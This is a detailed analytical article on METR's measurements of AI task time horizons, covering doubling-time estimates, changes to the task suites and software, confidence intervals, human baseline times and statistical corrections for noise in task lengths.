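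Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on TH1.1 would have required major changes to their scaffolds, so METR combined their TH1 values with the TH1.1 values of later AI models to obtain the 196.5-day doubling time. The close match with the 195.8 days on TH1 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both fits share their three earliest points, which are far from the rest and so strongly affect the slope. Still, new measurements would probably have changed little for GPT-2. All 73 added tasks come from HCAST, where the shortest tasks take a minute, and GPT-2's horizon is two seconds. Even halving that horizon would add only one doubling to the roughly 13 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, shortening the doubling time between them by about 7%.

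METR also skipped AI models that had been far from the frontier, since they were unlikely to affect the trend. That is reasonable for a trend line based on record-setting models. But the January results also left out Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had all set records on TH1 under the strict rule. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out at almost the same time as Claude Opus 4.5 but scored so far below it that leaving it out probably made the end of the line steeper. METR added it in February.

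Later gaps in the data are also systematic. METR prioritises evaluations that help assess the risks of AI models acting autonomously, and its chart covers only public models. Its separate investigation of Anthropic, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, also covered unreleased models.

### Several choices varied together

Kwa and colleagues measured the combined effect of several choices on one forecast, the date when leading AI models reach a one-month horizon. For each source of error, they altered the data at random 10,000 times and extrapolated the trend again each time. In some runs they resampled the tasks, the attempts or the AI models. In others they switched the weighting for task families on or off and varied regularisation strength between 0.01 and 0.2, which gave ten combinations. To represent uncertainty in the human times,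 they multiplied every task's length by a random factor based on how much baseliners differed.

The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval ends in mid-2030 in the paper's discussion section, a year earlier than in its introduction.

This interval did not account for the choice of starting year. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend, the median date was 2027 or even late 2026. Changing the starting year moved the median by about two years, roughly the full width of the interval from all the other choices combined. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier AI models.

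The random changes also understate some errors, because random factors drawn separately for each task mostly cancel out, whereas a tendency to overestimate all the long tasks would not. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which the analysis leaves out.

### Steady growth, acceleration or a slowdown

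Fitting a straight line to METR's chart assumes steady exponential growth. Jonas Moss tested this assumption in his February 2026 post criticising the 80% horizons. Unlike METR, he estimated the AI models' abilities and the trend in a single fit. In this fit, ability follows a curve over release dates, and each AI model can lie above or below the curve.

Moss compared four curves: the straight line, a quadratic and a power law that both came out faster than exponential, and a saturating curve that levelled off. All four fit the TH1.1 results, which ran up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about equally well. Each had a Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities) of 0.067. In the forecasts, though, the saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three always did eventually. Moss concluded that the forecast depends largely on the forecaster's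 prior assumptions.

For example, suppose that after t years one curve has risen by 3t doublings and another by 2.4t + 0.2t². The curves meet at the start and again after three years, and in between they differ by at most 0.45 of a doubling. That is a factor of 1.4, which is less than METR's usual error bars of about a factor of two. After six years, the second curve, which accelerates, is 3.6 doublings ahead, a factor of 12.

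A METR researcher replied that the TH1.1 data start only in 2023, and that some of Moss's curves would probably fit badly if fitted to data going back to 2019. He expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best. Moss then refitted the curves to both suites combined. Their scores were still nearly equal, but the early AI models produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. Moss saw little reason to go back so far for a forecast, and said that if he had started with the older data, he would have tried two straight lines meeting at about the time of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

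METR made its own comparison in 2025, using AI models from 2019 to March 2025. Exponential growth fit much better than linear growth in hours or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The second reason largely supports Moss, since results from before a slowdown cannot show when it will come.

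However, Moss's comparison was not a strong test of the curves. Besides the Brier score, he used a leave-one-out score, which is usually computed by removing one result at a time and predicting it from the rest. An AI model's results on other tasks already reveal its ability, and Moss's fit lets that ability depart from the curve. The shape of the curve therefore makes little difference to the prediction, so we would expect similar scores even if one shape were wrong.

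Epoch AI used a harder test, predicting later AI models from earlier ones. It fitted eight curves to METR's horizons up to January 2024, checked them against later releases, and repeated this with the cutoff moved forward one AI model at a time. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. Steady exponential growth since 2023 did worse than accelerating curves. Across METR's horizons and two other measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and for all others. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

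This is decent evidence against one constant rate since 2023, but it has weaknesses. The people who chose the eight curves could already see the data. Epoch AI also gave every AI model equal weight, however uncertain its horizon. And the test cannot distinguish a single change of pace in 2024 from an ongoing acceleration, although the two imply very different horizons a few years later.

If reasoning models brought a one-off jump, the 88.6-day figure combines that jump with the growth before and after it, and the pace afterwards would be slower. The TH1.1 values are consistent with this. The horizon doubled about every 74 days between GPT-4o and o3, but only every 158 days between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

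### Leaving out one AI model at a time

Epoch AI also checked whether its ranking of the curves depended on any single AI model. It dropped one observation at a time or, for its daily series, one consecutive tenth of the data at a time. It counted a curve among the best performers if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

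The same check shows which AI models most affect a doubling time. The January announcement includes TH1.1 horizons for five models that set records from 2024 on: GPT-4o (5 minutes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). A line fitted to these five gives a doubling time of 90 days, close to METR's 88.6. Dropping any of the middle three leaves it at 90 or 91 days. Dropping Claude Opus 4.5 lowers it to 81, and dropping GPT-4o raises it to 120. The recent trend therefore depends heavily on which model it starts from, even when the starting year stays the same.

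Leaving out one AI model can expose an influential point of this kind, but not an error that affects several models. If METR overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would both be too high, and removing either one would still leave the other pulling the fitted line up. Every re-fit also uses the same tasks and the same starting year.

Deleting a point does not test the frontier rule either, because another AI model might have taken its place. Without GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 122 minutes would have been a record on TH1, and METR would have included that point in its fit instead.

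## Measuring the same AI models on a changed set of tasks

Measuring how much the tasks matter requires changing them and testing the same AI models again, because removing models or moving the starting year leaves the tasks unchanged. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced its TH1 suite with TH1.1. METR made the switch for practical reasons, but it works as a natural experiment in how a different, equally defensible choice of tasks affects the numbers. The experiment isn't clean, because METR changed its testing software at the same time.

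### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. It had left the new tasks out in 2025, but they had since passed its quality checks. The tasks it removed or rewrote generally had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. The two suites have 102 identical tasks, which make up less than half of TH1.1.

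The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, down from six in TH1, and the other 26 times are estimates.

The table shows how the 50% horizons changed for seven AI models.

| AI model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
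| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the measured horizons of the weakest AI models and lengthened those of the stronger ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The choice of suite can also create or remove measured progress between neighbouring releases. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version on TH1, but the two are almost equal on TH1.1.

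METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. The doubling time fell by about 20%, from 165.3 days under TH1 to 130.8 days under TH1.1. The growth rate is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose by 26%. Annual growth in time horizons rises from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold on the trend since 2023, and from tenfold to 17-fold on the trend since 2024. Extending the trend since 2024 for two years gives growth of about 100-fold under TH1 and about 300-fold under TH1.1.

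### The slope from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered the measured horizon of the first GPT-4 and raised that of GPT-5, which makes progress between the two models look faster. GPT-5 came out 877 days after the first GPT-4. On TH1, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes in that time, which is 4.68 doublings, or one every 188 days. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.93 doublings, or one every 148 days.

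TH1.1 therefore adds about 1.26 doublings to the same period. GPT-4's lower horizon and GPT-5's higher one each account for 0.63.

The size of the effect depends on which two models are compared. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the starting point, the doubling time falls by 32%, from 159 days to 109. With the March version and Claude Opus 4.5 as the endpoints, it falls by only 12%, from 172 days to 151.

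Up to GPT-5, switching to the new suite changes the estimates much as the length-dependent error H = c·h^k would, with k at about 1.27. A curve of that form through GPT-4 and GPT-5 would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68 minutes and o3 at 131, fairly close to the measured 60 and 121. It would also put Claude Opus 4.5 at about nine hours, but METR measured five hours and 20 minutes. TH1.1 therefore makes growth look faster up to August 2025 and slower afterwards. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 102 days on TH1 and every 188 days on TH1.1. The intervals around both horizons are too wide for either rate to mean much alone, but anyone looking for a speed-up or slowdown in late 2025 would have reached opposite conclusions from the two suites.

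### New tasks or new software

METR ran TH1 on Vivaria, a program it built in 2023 to set up tasks and manage AI models' attempts at them. It then moved to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute that does the same job. To separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software, METR tested three AI models on each set of tasks with each program. The last column of the table gives the doubling time implied by GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released 338 days apart.

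| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 min | 56 min | 94 min | 101 days |
| TH1 tasks, Inspect | 6.0 min | 59 min | 78 min | 91 days |
| TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | 6 min | 56 min | 116 min | 79 days |
| TH1.1 tasks, Inspect | 5 min | 57 min | 119 min | 74 days |

Changing only the tasks shortens the doubling time by 22 days under Vivaria and 17 under Inspect. Changing only the software shortens it by 10 days on the old tasks and 5 on the new ones. The tasks therefore account for roughly three quarters of the combined change, which agrees with METR's judgement that the software had a relatively small effect. METR rounded the TH1.1 horizons in this comparison to whole minutes, but rounding GPT-4o's horizon changes the doubling time by only two or three days in either direction.

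The effects of changing the tasks and changing the software can be harder to separate for a single AI model. Either change alone cut GPT-4o's horizon from about nine minutes to six, while both together cut it to five. Whichever change is counted first therefore accounts for more of the drop.

The first GPT-4 gives cleaner evidence of the effect of changing the tasks, because METR tested it on the new tasks with the old software, Vivaria. Its time horizon fell 35%, and the change of software did not contribute to that drop. The drop accounts for half of the extra growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, the TH1.1 line begins with a result from Vivaria and ends with results from the new software, Inspect. If Inspect would lower GPT-4's horizon as it lowered GPT-4o's, using Inspect throughout would make the line even steeper.

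Chance also affects time horizons, because an AI model's performance varies when it repeats a task. METR compared five models' scores under the two programs, task by task, on the TH1 tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold or prompts suited them. The other three showed no significant difference, yet the horizon of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose 34%, from 122 minutes to 164. Some of GPT-5's 55% rise could therefore also be due to chance.

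### What the confidence intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs at random. According to Barry's note for METR, TH1.1 has about 80 families, each with one to 20 tasks. Each redraw includes as many families as the suite, but the same family can appear more than once. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

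A redraw therefore leaves out any given family about 37% of the time. This matters most for strong AI models, which fail few tasks. Suppose nearly all of an AI model's failures on long tasks come from three families. About 5% of redraws will include none of the three, and in those redraws the model appears to succeed at almost everything. The data then set hardly any upper limit on its horizon, so the top of the interval is far above the estimate.

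The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1 had this lopsided shape, running from 110 to 1,268 minutes around an estimate of 289, so its upper end was 4.4 times the estimate. On TH1.1, which has twice as many long tasks, the upper end is 2.3 times the estimate. The problem returned a few months later with Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval was 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing, about that result, that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

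The trend is more certain than these intervals suggest, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change the slope. Shared errors also matter less when comparing two AI models. Because both were tested on the same tasks, one can do better in nearly every redraw even when their intervals overlap widely.

Errors in the two horizons only partly cancel when the doubling time is calculated. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that last minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks that last hours, so an unlucky choice of long tasks affects GPT-5's horizon but barely affects GPT-4's. If both TH1.1 horizons are too long by a factor of two, a typical error, the doubling time between them is still 148 days. If GPT-4's is too short and GPT-5's too long by that factor, the true doubling time is 223 days. In the reverse case, it is 111 days. The move to TH1.1 shifted the two horizons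 in opposite directions, so those changes did not cancel.

METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, though only barely. METR adds that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap. A rough calculation shows that the overlap makes the difference between the two estimates larger relative to its standard error. The old and new trends rise by 2.2 and 2.8 doublings per year, each with a standard error of about 0.28. If the suites had no tasks in common, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable. But the 102 shared tasks give the estimates a correlation of about one half (102/√(170 × 228)), which makes the difference about two standard errors.

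Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks when it updated the suite. It considers the new suite better and accepts that the number now measures something slightly different.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 drew attention to how few tasks determined the leading horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's view that the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise. It also said that the test covers only 14 samples and referred readers to a critique by Shashwat Goel. TH1 had 170 tasks, and the 14 that Goel counted were those that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained the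 leading horizons for most of 2025.

Goel argued that with so few tasks in that range, one or two more successes noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. An AI company could gain those successes without seeing the tasks, because METR has published the topics of the HCAST tasks, and most in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. Companies have commercial reasons to train AI models in those skills anyway, so METR's suite may measure skills they already focus on.

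Goel used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how a few tasks can change a horizon estimate. The model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours. Goel counted only six of those longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and suspected that Anthropic had held back on training this skill because people could misuse it. If he is right, the subject of those few tasks lowered the horizon more than their length did.

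Fourteen tasks between one and four hours long amount to about seven per doubling of length. If the tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and the slope of the curve is fixed, solving one more task raises a model's horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and solving two more raises it by 22%. Goel's warning is therefore well founded for AI models released weeks apart, whose horizons may differ by no more than that. It applies less to the trend over several years, because a company's model would have to solve about seven more tasks to double its horizon.

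Goel also suspected that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. He took only each AI model's overall success rate, fixed the slope at 0.7 and recovered much the same trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves produce an exponential trend, and gave an example with a straight line in place of the logistic function.

The reply is right about the curve, which converts success rates into task lengths but doesn't affect when those rates rise. If AI models had stopped improving on METR's tasks for a year, their horizons would have stopped growing too. Still, Goel's calculation means that a horizon is close to a restatement of the share of METR's tasks that an AI model solves, which makes the composition of the suite even more important.

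Another objection in the critique was that task length predicts success well only because the suite includes tasks that take a few seconds. A reader repeated the regression without the very short tasks. Average success fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 in the original, but the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.51 instead of 0.83. METR had run a similar check on the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of its paper. Without these tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. The short tasks evidently do not create the trend, but among longer tasks, length leaves much of the difference in difficulty unexplained.

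### Leaving out the public tasks

Most of METR's tasks are private, which makes it harder for AI companies to train on them, deliberately or by accident. The public tasks in TH1.1 are one of the 66 tasks that take people seconds, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. In a note for METR, Barry recalculated every horizon using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

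A handful of tasks caused the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four of the RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved three of these every time and the fourth in 86% of attempts. On one public HCAST task, which involves finding a formula that fits data, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of attempts.

This pattern could mean the AI model had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. In the RE-Bench tasks, the AI model has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Claude Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of this type. Barry thinks the high scores are genuine and that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

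The choice of tasks greatly affects short-run comparisons. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. If GPT-5.2's horizon changes by no more than 10% on the private tasks, as most models' horizons do, Claude Opus 4.6's lead shrinks from 100% to between 10% and 30%. The effect is smaller over a longer period. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time would lengthen from about 138 days to about 153.

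An analyst could reasonably include RE-Bench or leave it out. Private tasks are a safer basis for comparison when a company's training data are unknown, but leaving out RE-Bench removes five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, a range where METR already has few tasks.

### Horizons above 16 hours

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the result still prompted a weekend of debate on X, in which one enthusiast suggested that AI was "taking off".

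The notice reflects saturation, which sets in well before an AI model solves every task. With the shallow slope METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, about 0.6, an AI model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 51% of 15-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon on 61%. Across the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, doubling the horizon adds about three solved tasks. The count varies by about as much depending on which tasks METR happened to include, with a standard error of √(31 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.8. METR can therefore barely distinguish an AI model at this level from one with twice its horizon. The real error is probably larger, since some of the long tasks are similar to each other.

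When a set of tasks is saturated, the trend depends on how analysts treat these uncertain readings. Plotting every AI model above the limit at 16 hours makes growth appear to stop there. Leaving those AI models out removes the highest readings, so the line ends early and can miss a recent acceleration. Plotting the estimates as they are keeps all the AI models but gives the noisiest points a strong influence on the slope, because they lie at the end of the line. More attempts by the same AI models would not help much, because there are too few tasks that they fail.

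### The TH2 suite

In November 2026 METR replaced its TH1.1 task suite with TH2. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 3.6-month doubling time based on TH2. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the additions as more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some of METR's new tests also require judgement, and AI models did worse on these than on coding.

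Longer tasks address saturation if the strongest AI models fail enough of them to put an upper limit on the models' time horizons. They also make the results depend more on estimated task lengths, because few people can attempt such tasks under timed conditions.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 89 days for the line since 2024 on TH1.1. This 21-day difference doesn't show that progress has slowed. METR's previous change of suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by about as much, from 109 days to 89. The two estimates were also made ten months apart, with new AI models released in between. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the tasks would require comparing the same AI models over the same period on both suites.

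A change in the kind of task can also look like a change in the trend. If the longest tasks in a suite are also the most open-ended, an AI model may fail them because they are open-ended rather than because they are long. Its measured horizon would then be shorter than on a suite of equally long but less open-ended tasks. Early AI models, whose horizons depend on short tasks, would be largely unaffected, so the measured trend would rise more slowly.

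Combining results from two task suites in one trend, as METR did with TH1 and TH1.1 for its trend since 2019, adds another source of error. If horizons double every 110 days for two years, they double 6.6 times. If the new suite lengthens only the latest horizons by 55%, as TH1.1 did for GPT-5, it adds 0.63 of a doubling, and the apparent doubling time between the first and last AI models falls to 100 days. Shortening the latest horizons by the same factor would raise it to about 121 days. Testing AI models from across the whole period on both suites would reveal such a shift. If only the newest AI models were tested on both, it would be unclear whether the suites also disagree about the older ones.

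## How long the tasks take people

A horizon in hours is only as accurate as the human times behind it. METR can time several people on a ten-minute task in an afternoon, but a 20-hour task takes a specialist days, and they may still not solve it. Human times therefore get less reliable as tasks get longer, and the horizons of the newest AI models depend mostly on the longest tasks.

### Who METR times and how it pays them

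METR used outside contractors for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to Kwa and colleagues. The contractors worked in the same software environment as the AI models. METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could catch cheating, and it discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

METR paid for up to eight hours per task, with a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. The speed bonus probably makes the recorded times shorter than the same work would take in an ordinary job. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or quitting, then moving on to another.

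Baseliners succeeded in 51% of attempts by the count in the main text of the 2025 paper, but 62% by the count in its appendix, which lists only about 460 attempts. Their success rate on longer tasks was often below half. Kwa and colleagues consider the baseliners' 50% horizon of about an hour and a half artificially low, because so many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

METR timed its own employees on the 66 single-step tasks, using a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered. METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which would make up most of the measured time for a two-second task. The employees made three or four attempts at each task, and 236 of the 249 attempts succeeded.

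METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours because baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so the tasks have no measured length. Baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the average score that METR later used as the passing score for AI models. A higher passing score makes the AI models' horizons shorter.

### Leaving out failed attempts

METR averages the times of successful attempts only, for two reasons. Measuring how the chance of success on each task grows with time would take far more attempts than METR could afford. Many people also failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise in the field.

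Leaving out failed attempts shortens the estimated human times, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. Suppose three people would need two, four and eight hours for a task, and the slowest quits after five. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours. If the third person had finished, the mean of all three times would have been four hours.

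Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest on long tasks, where failures are most common. If so, the chart understates the horizons of the newest AI models the most, and progress is faster than it shows. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Even if the smallest increase applied to the oldest AI model and the largest to the newest, this would widen the gap between them by only a fifth of a doubling. At the pace since 2024, that would shorten the doubling time by two or three days.

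Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and because it predicts AI models' success better than the ordinary mean does. The geometric mean estimates the median time among people who complete the task.

Contractors' times overstate the length of the shortest tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the length of short tasks much more than that of long ones, so it especially raises the estimated horizons of GPT-4-era AI models. If the first GPT-4's horizon were half its published value, the doubling time from that model to Claude Opus 4.6 would fall from about 138 days to 122.

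### Newcomers and maintainers

A baseliner knows the field but is new to the project, whereas in real software work the person who fixes a bug has often maintained the code for years. METR designs its tasks to need little background, but the people in the recordings still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two. They recorded how long the maintainers took to resolve them, had contractors try some of the same issues, and ran three AI models on all of them. Maintainers then scored the solutions as if reviewing a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant they would accept the solution as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed small changes before they would accept it. The table shows the four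 issues that have times for both groups, along with the average scores of OpenAI's o1.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor (score) | Ratio | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.875 |
| 8, a change to the bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | about 5.5 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 14 | 0.85 |
| 11, comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6 | 0 |

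Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The paper concludes that AI models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A rough calculation for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, supports this. The logistic curve with a slope of β = 1 predicts an average success rate on these four issues of 83% using the maintainers' times and 31% using the contractors' times. The average score was 43%, closer to the second prediction, though four issues are too few to be conclusive.

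A two-hour horizon is therefore best understood as two hours of work for a capable newcomer. At the ratios in the table, o3's 110-minute horizon corresponds to 6 to 20 minutes of a maintainer's time. The contractors, as newcomers, often struggled because they did not know the tools in the codebase, whereas the AI models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context. On issue 11, which needed only simple comments, the three AI models together failed about 30 times.

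A constant ratio between contractor and maintainer times would not affect the doubling time, but the ratio may shrink on longer tasks. In the table, Issue 8 took a maintainer four times as long as the others, but it took a contractor only 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. Part of the time a contractor spends learning a codebase is the same for short and long tasks, which would produce this pattern. If so, horizons measured in maintainer time would grow faster than METR's. This evidence comes from a single issue, though, and the contractor's solution to it was not good enough to accept, so a complete one would have taken longer.

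Kwa and colleagues suspect a similar effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from public software projects. Its human times are estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. These estimates fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest tasks, which may partly explain why the doubling time on that benchmark is shorter.

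### Are the baseliners representative?

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin makes a broader complaint about the baseliners. He says METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, but he credits METR with being open about that problem and considers it less open about the sample.

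The 2025 paper partly answers Witkin's criticism. It discloses the contractors' education and experience, the employees' role in timing the shortest tasks, and the incentives in the pay scheme. It also warns that a time horizon always depends on the baseliners' skill and how well they know the work, which concedes Witkin's point about the level. A two-hour time horizon means two hours for these people, and nobody has shown how that would translate to the average software engineer.

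The 82 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with human attempts have only about 3.5 successful attempts each, so one unusually fast or slow person can noticeably change a task's length. Such errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a bias in who takes part does not. Graduates of leading universities who can earn a bonus for finishing quickly are probably faster than the average professional. That would make the human times, and therefore the AI models' horizons, too short, so METR would understate AI capability.

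Witkin's objection is less of a problem for the trend, which would be the same if the baseliners were uniformly faster or slower. The trend would be affected if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best baseliners, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether it did.

### Tasks without a valid baseline

If METR never asked anyone to try a task, or if everyone who tried it failed, there are no successful attempts to average. A researcher then estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert. In the 2025 paper, 12% of the suite's tasks had estimated lengths, based on evidence such as the length of similar tasks and of trial runs that did not follow the strict timing rules. In TH1.1, 29% of tasks had no valid baseline, by Nguyen and Fithian's count. Among TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more, the share was 84%, by METR's count.

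In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry measured the random error in both kinds of length. He treated each baseliner's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks with several successful attempts to find out how large that factor usually is. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the true length. Averaging reduces the error, so with four successful attempts, 80% of the averages should fall within a factor of about 1.65.

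To check the estimates, Barry used tasks whose length a researcher had estimated before a baseliner completed them. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the baseliner's time, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take four hours or 64. He could make this comparison only for tasks that someone completed, and researchers may be worse at estimating the tasks that nobody completed.

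### Why random errors favour the strongest AI models

Errors in recorded task lengths do not cancel out at the long end of the suite, even if they are equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that really take four hours and eight that take 16, and METR records a quarter of each group at half the true length and another quarter at double. Twelve tasks then have a recorded length of eight hours. Ten of these really take four hours and only two take 16, because there were more four-hour tasks to get wrong. The two tasks recorded at 32 hours both really take 16.

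An AI model that could do every four-hour task but no 16-hour task would succeed on ten of the twelve tasks supposed to take eight hours, so its measured horizon would be too long. A weaker model with a horizon of a few minutes gets no such advantage, because there are many tasks of about that length, and their lengths are underestimated about as often as they are overestimated.

The 80% horizon moves the other way. When METR records a long task as a short one, an AI model that fails it appears to have failed an easy task, and the fitted curve drops below 80% at too short a task length. Barry's rough guess is that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

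He first tried a simple correction, lowering every task length above eight hours to eight. He thinks several tasks do take at least that long, so he meant the cap to err on the low side. It shortened the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15% and changed those of older models less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap, which indicates that they don't result from a few wildly overestimated task lengths.

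But capping is a crude test. It lowers horizons even if the original lengths were right, and it does not correct a task that takes two hours but is recorded as taking six.

### Adding noise to estimate its effect

Barry's second method, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), adds errors to the data, which is easy to do, because an analyst cannot remove the unknown errors already there. If the added errors lengthen a horizon, the existing ones have probably lengthened it too.

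For each level of extra noise λ, Barry created 200 altered copies of the data and refitted the AI models' curves to every copy. He multiplied each task's length by a new random factor. When λ = 1, the added noise had the same variance (on a log scale) as the noise he believed was already there. Estimated lengths got larger random factors than timed ones, and the more successful attempts a task had, the smaller its factor. He left the single-step tasks alone. Then he fitted the relationship

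H(λ) = H(0)·e^(bλ)

where H(0) is the published horizon and b measures how strongly noise affects it. The total noise variance is proportional to 1 + λ, so λ = −1 represents data with no noise, and the corrected horizon is H(0)·e^(−b).

The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's published horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Under the fitted relationship, doubling the noise variance lengthens this AI model's horizon by 57%. Barry repeated the correction with three other curves from his note and with the private tasks alone.

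| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon, all tasks | Corrected 50% horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
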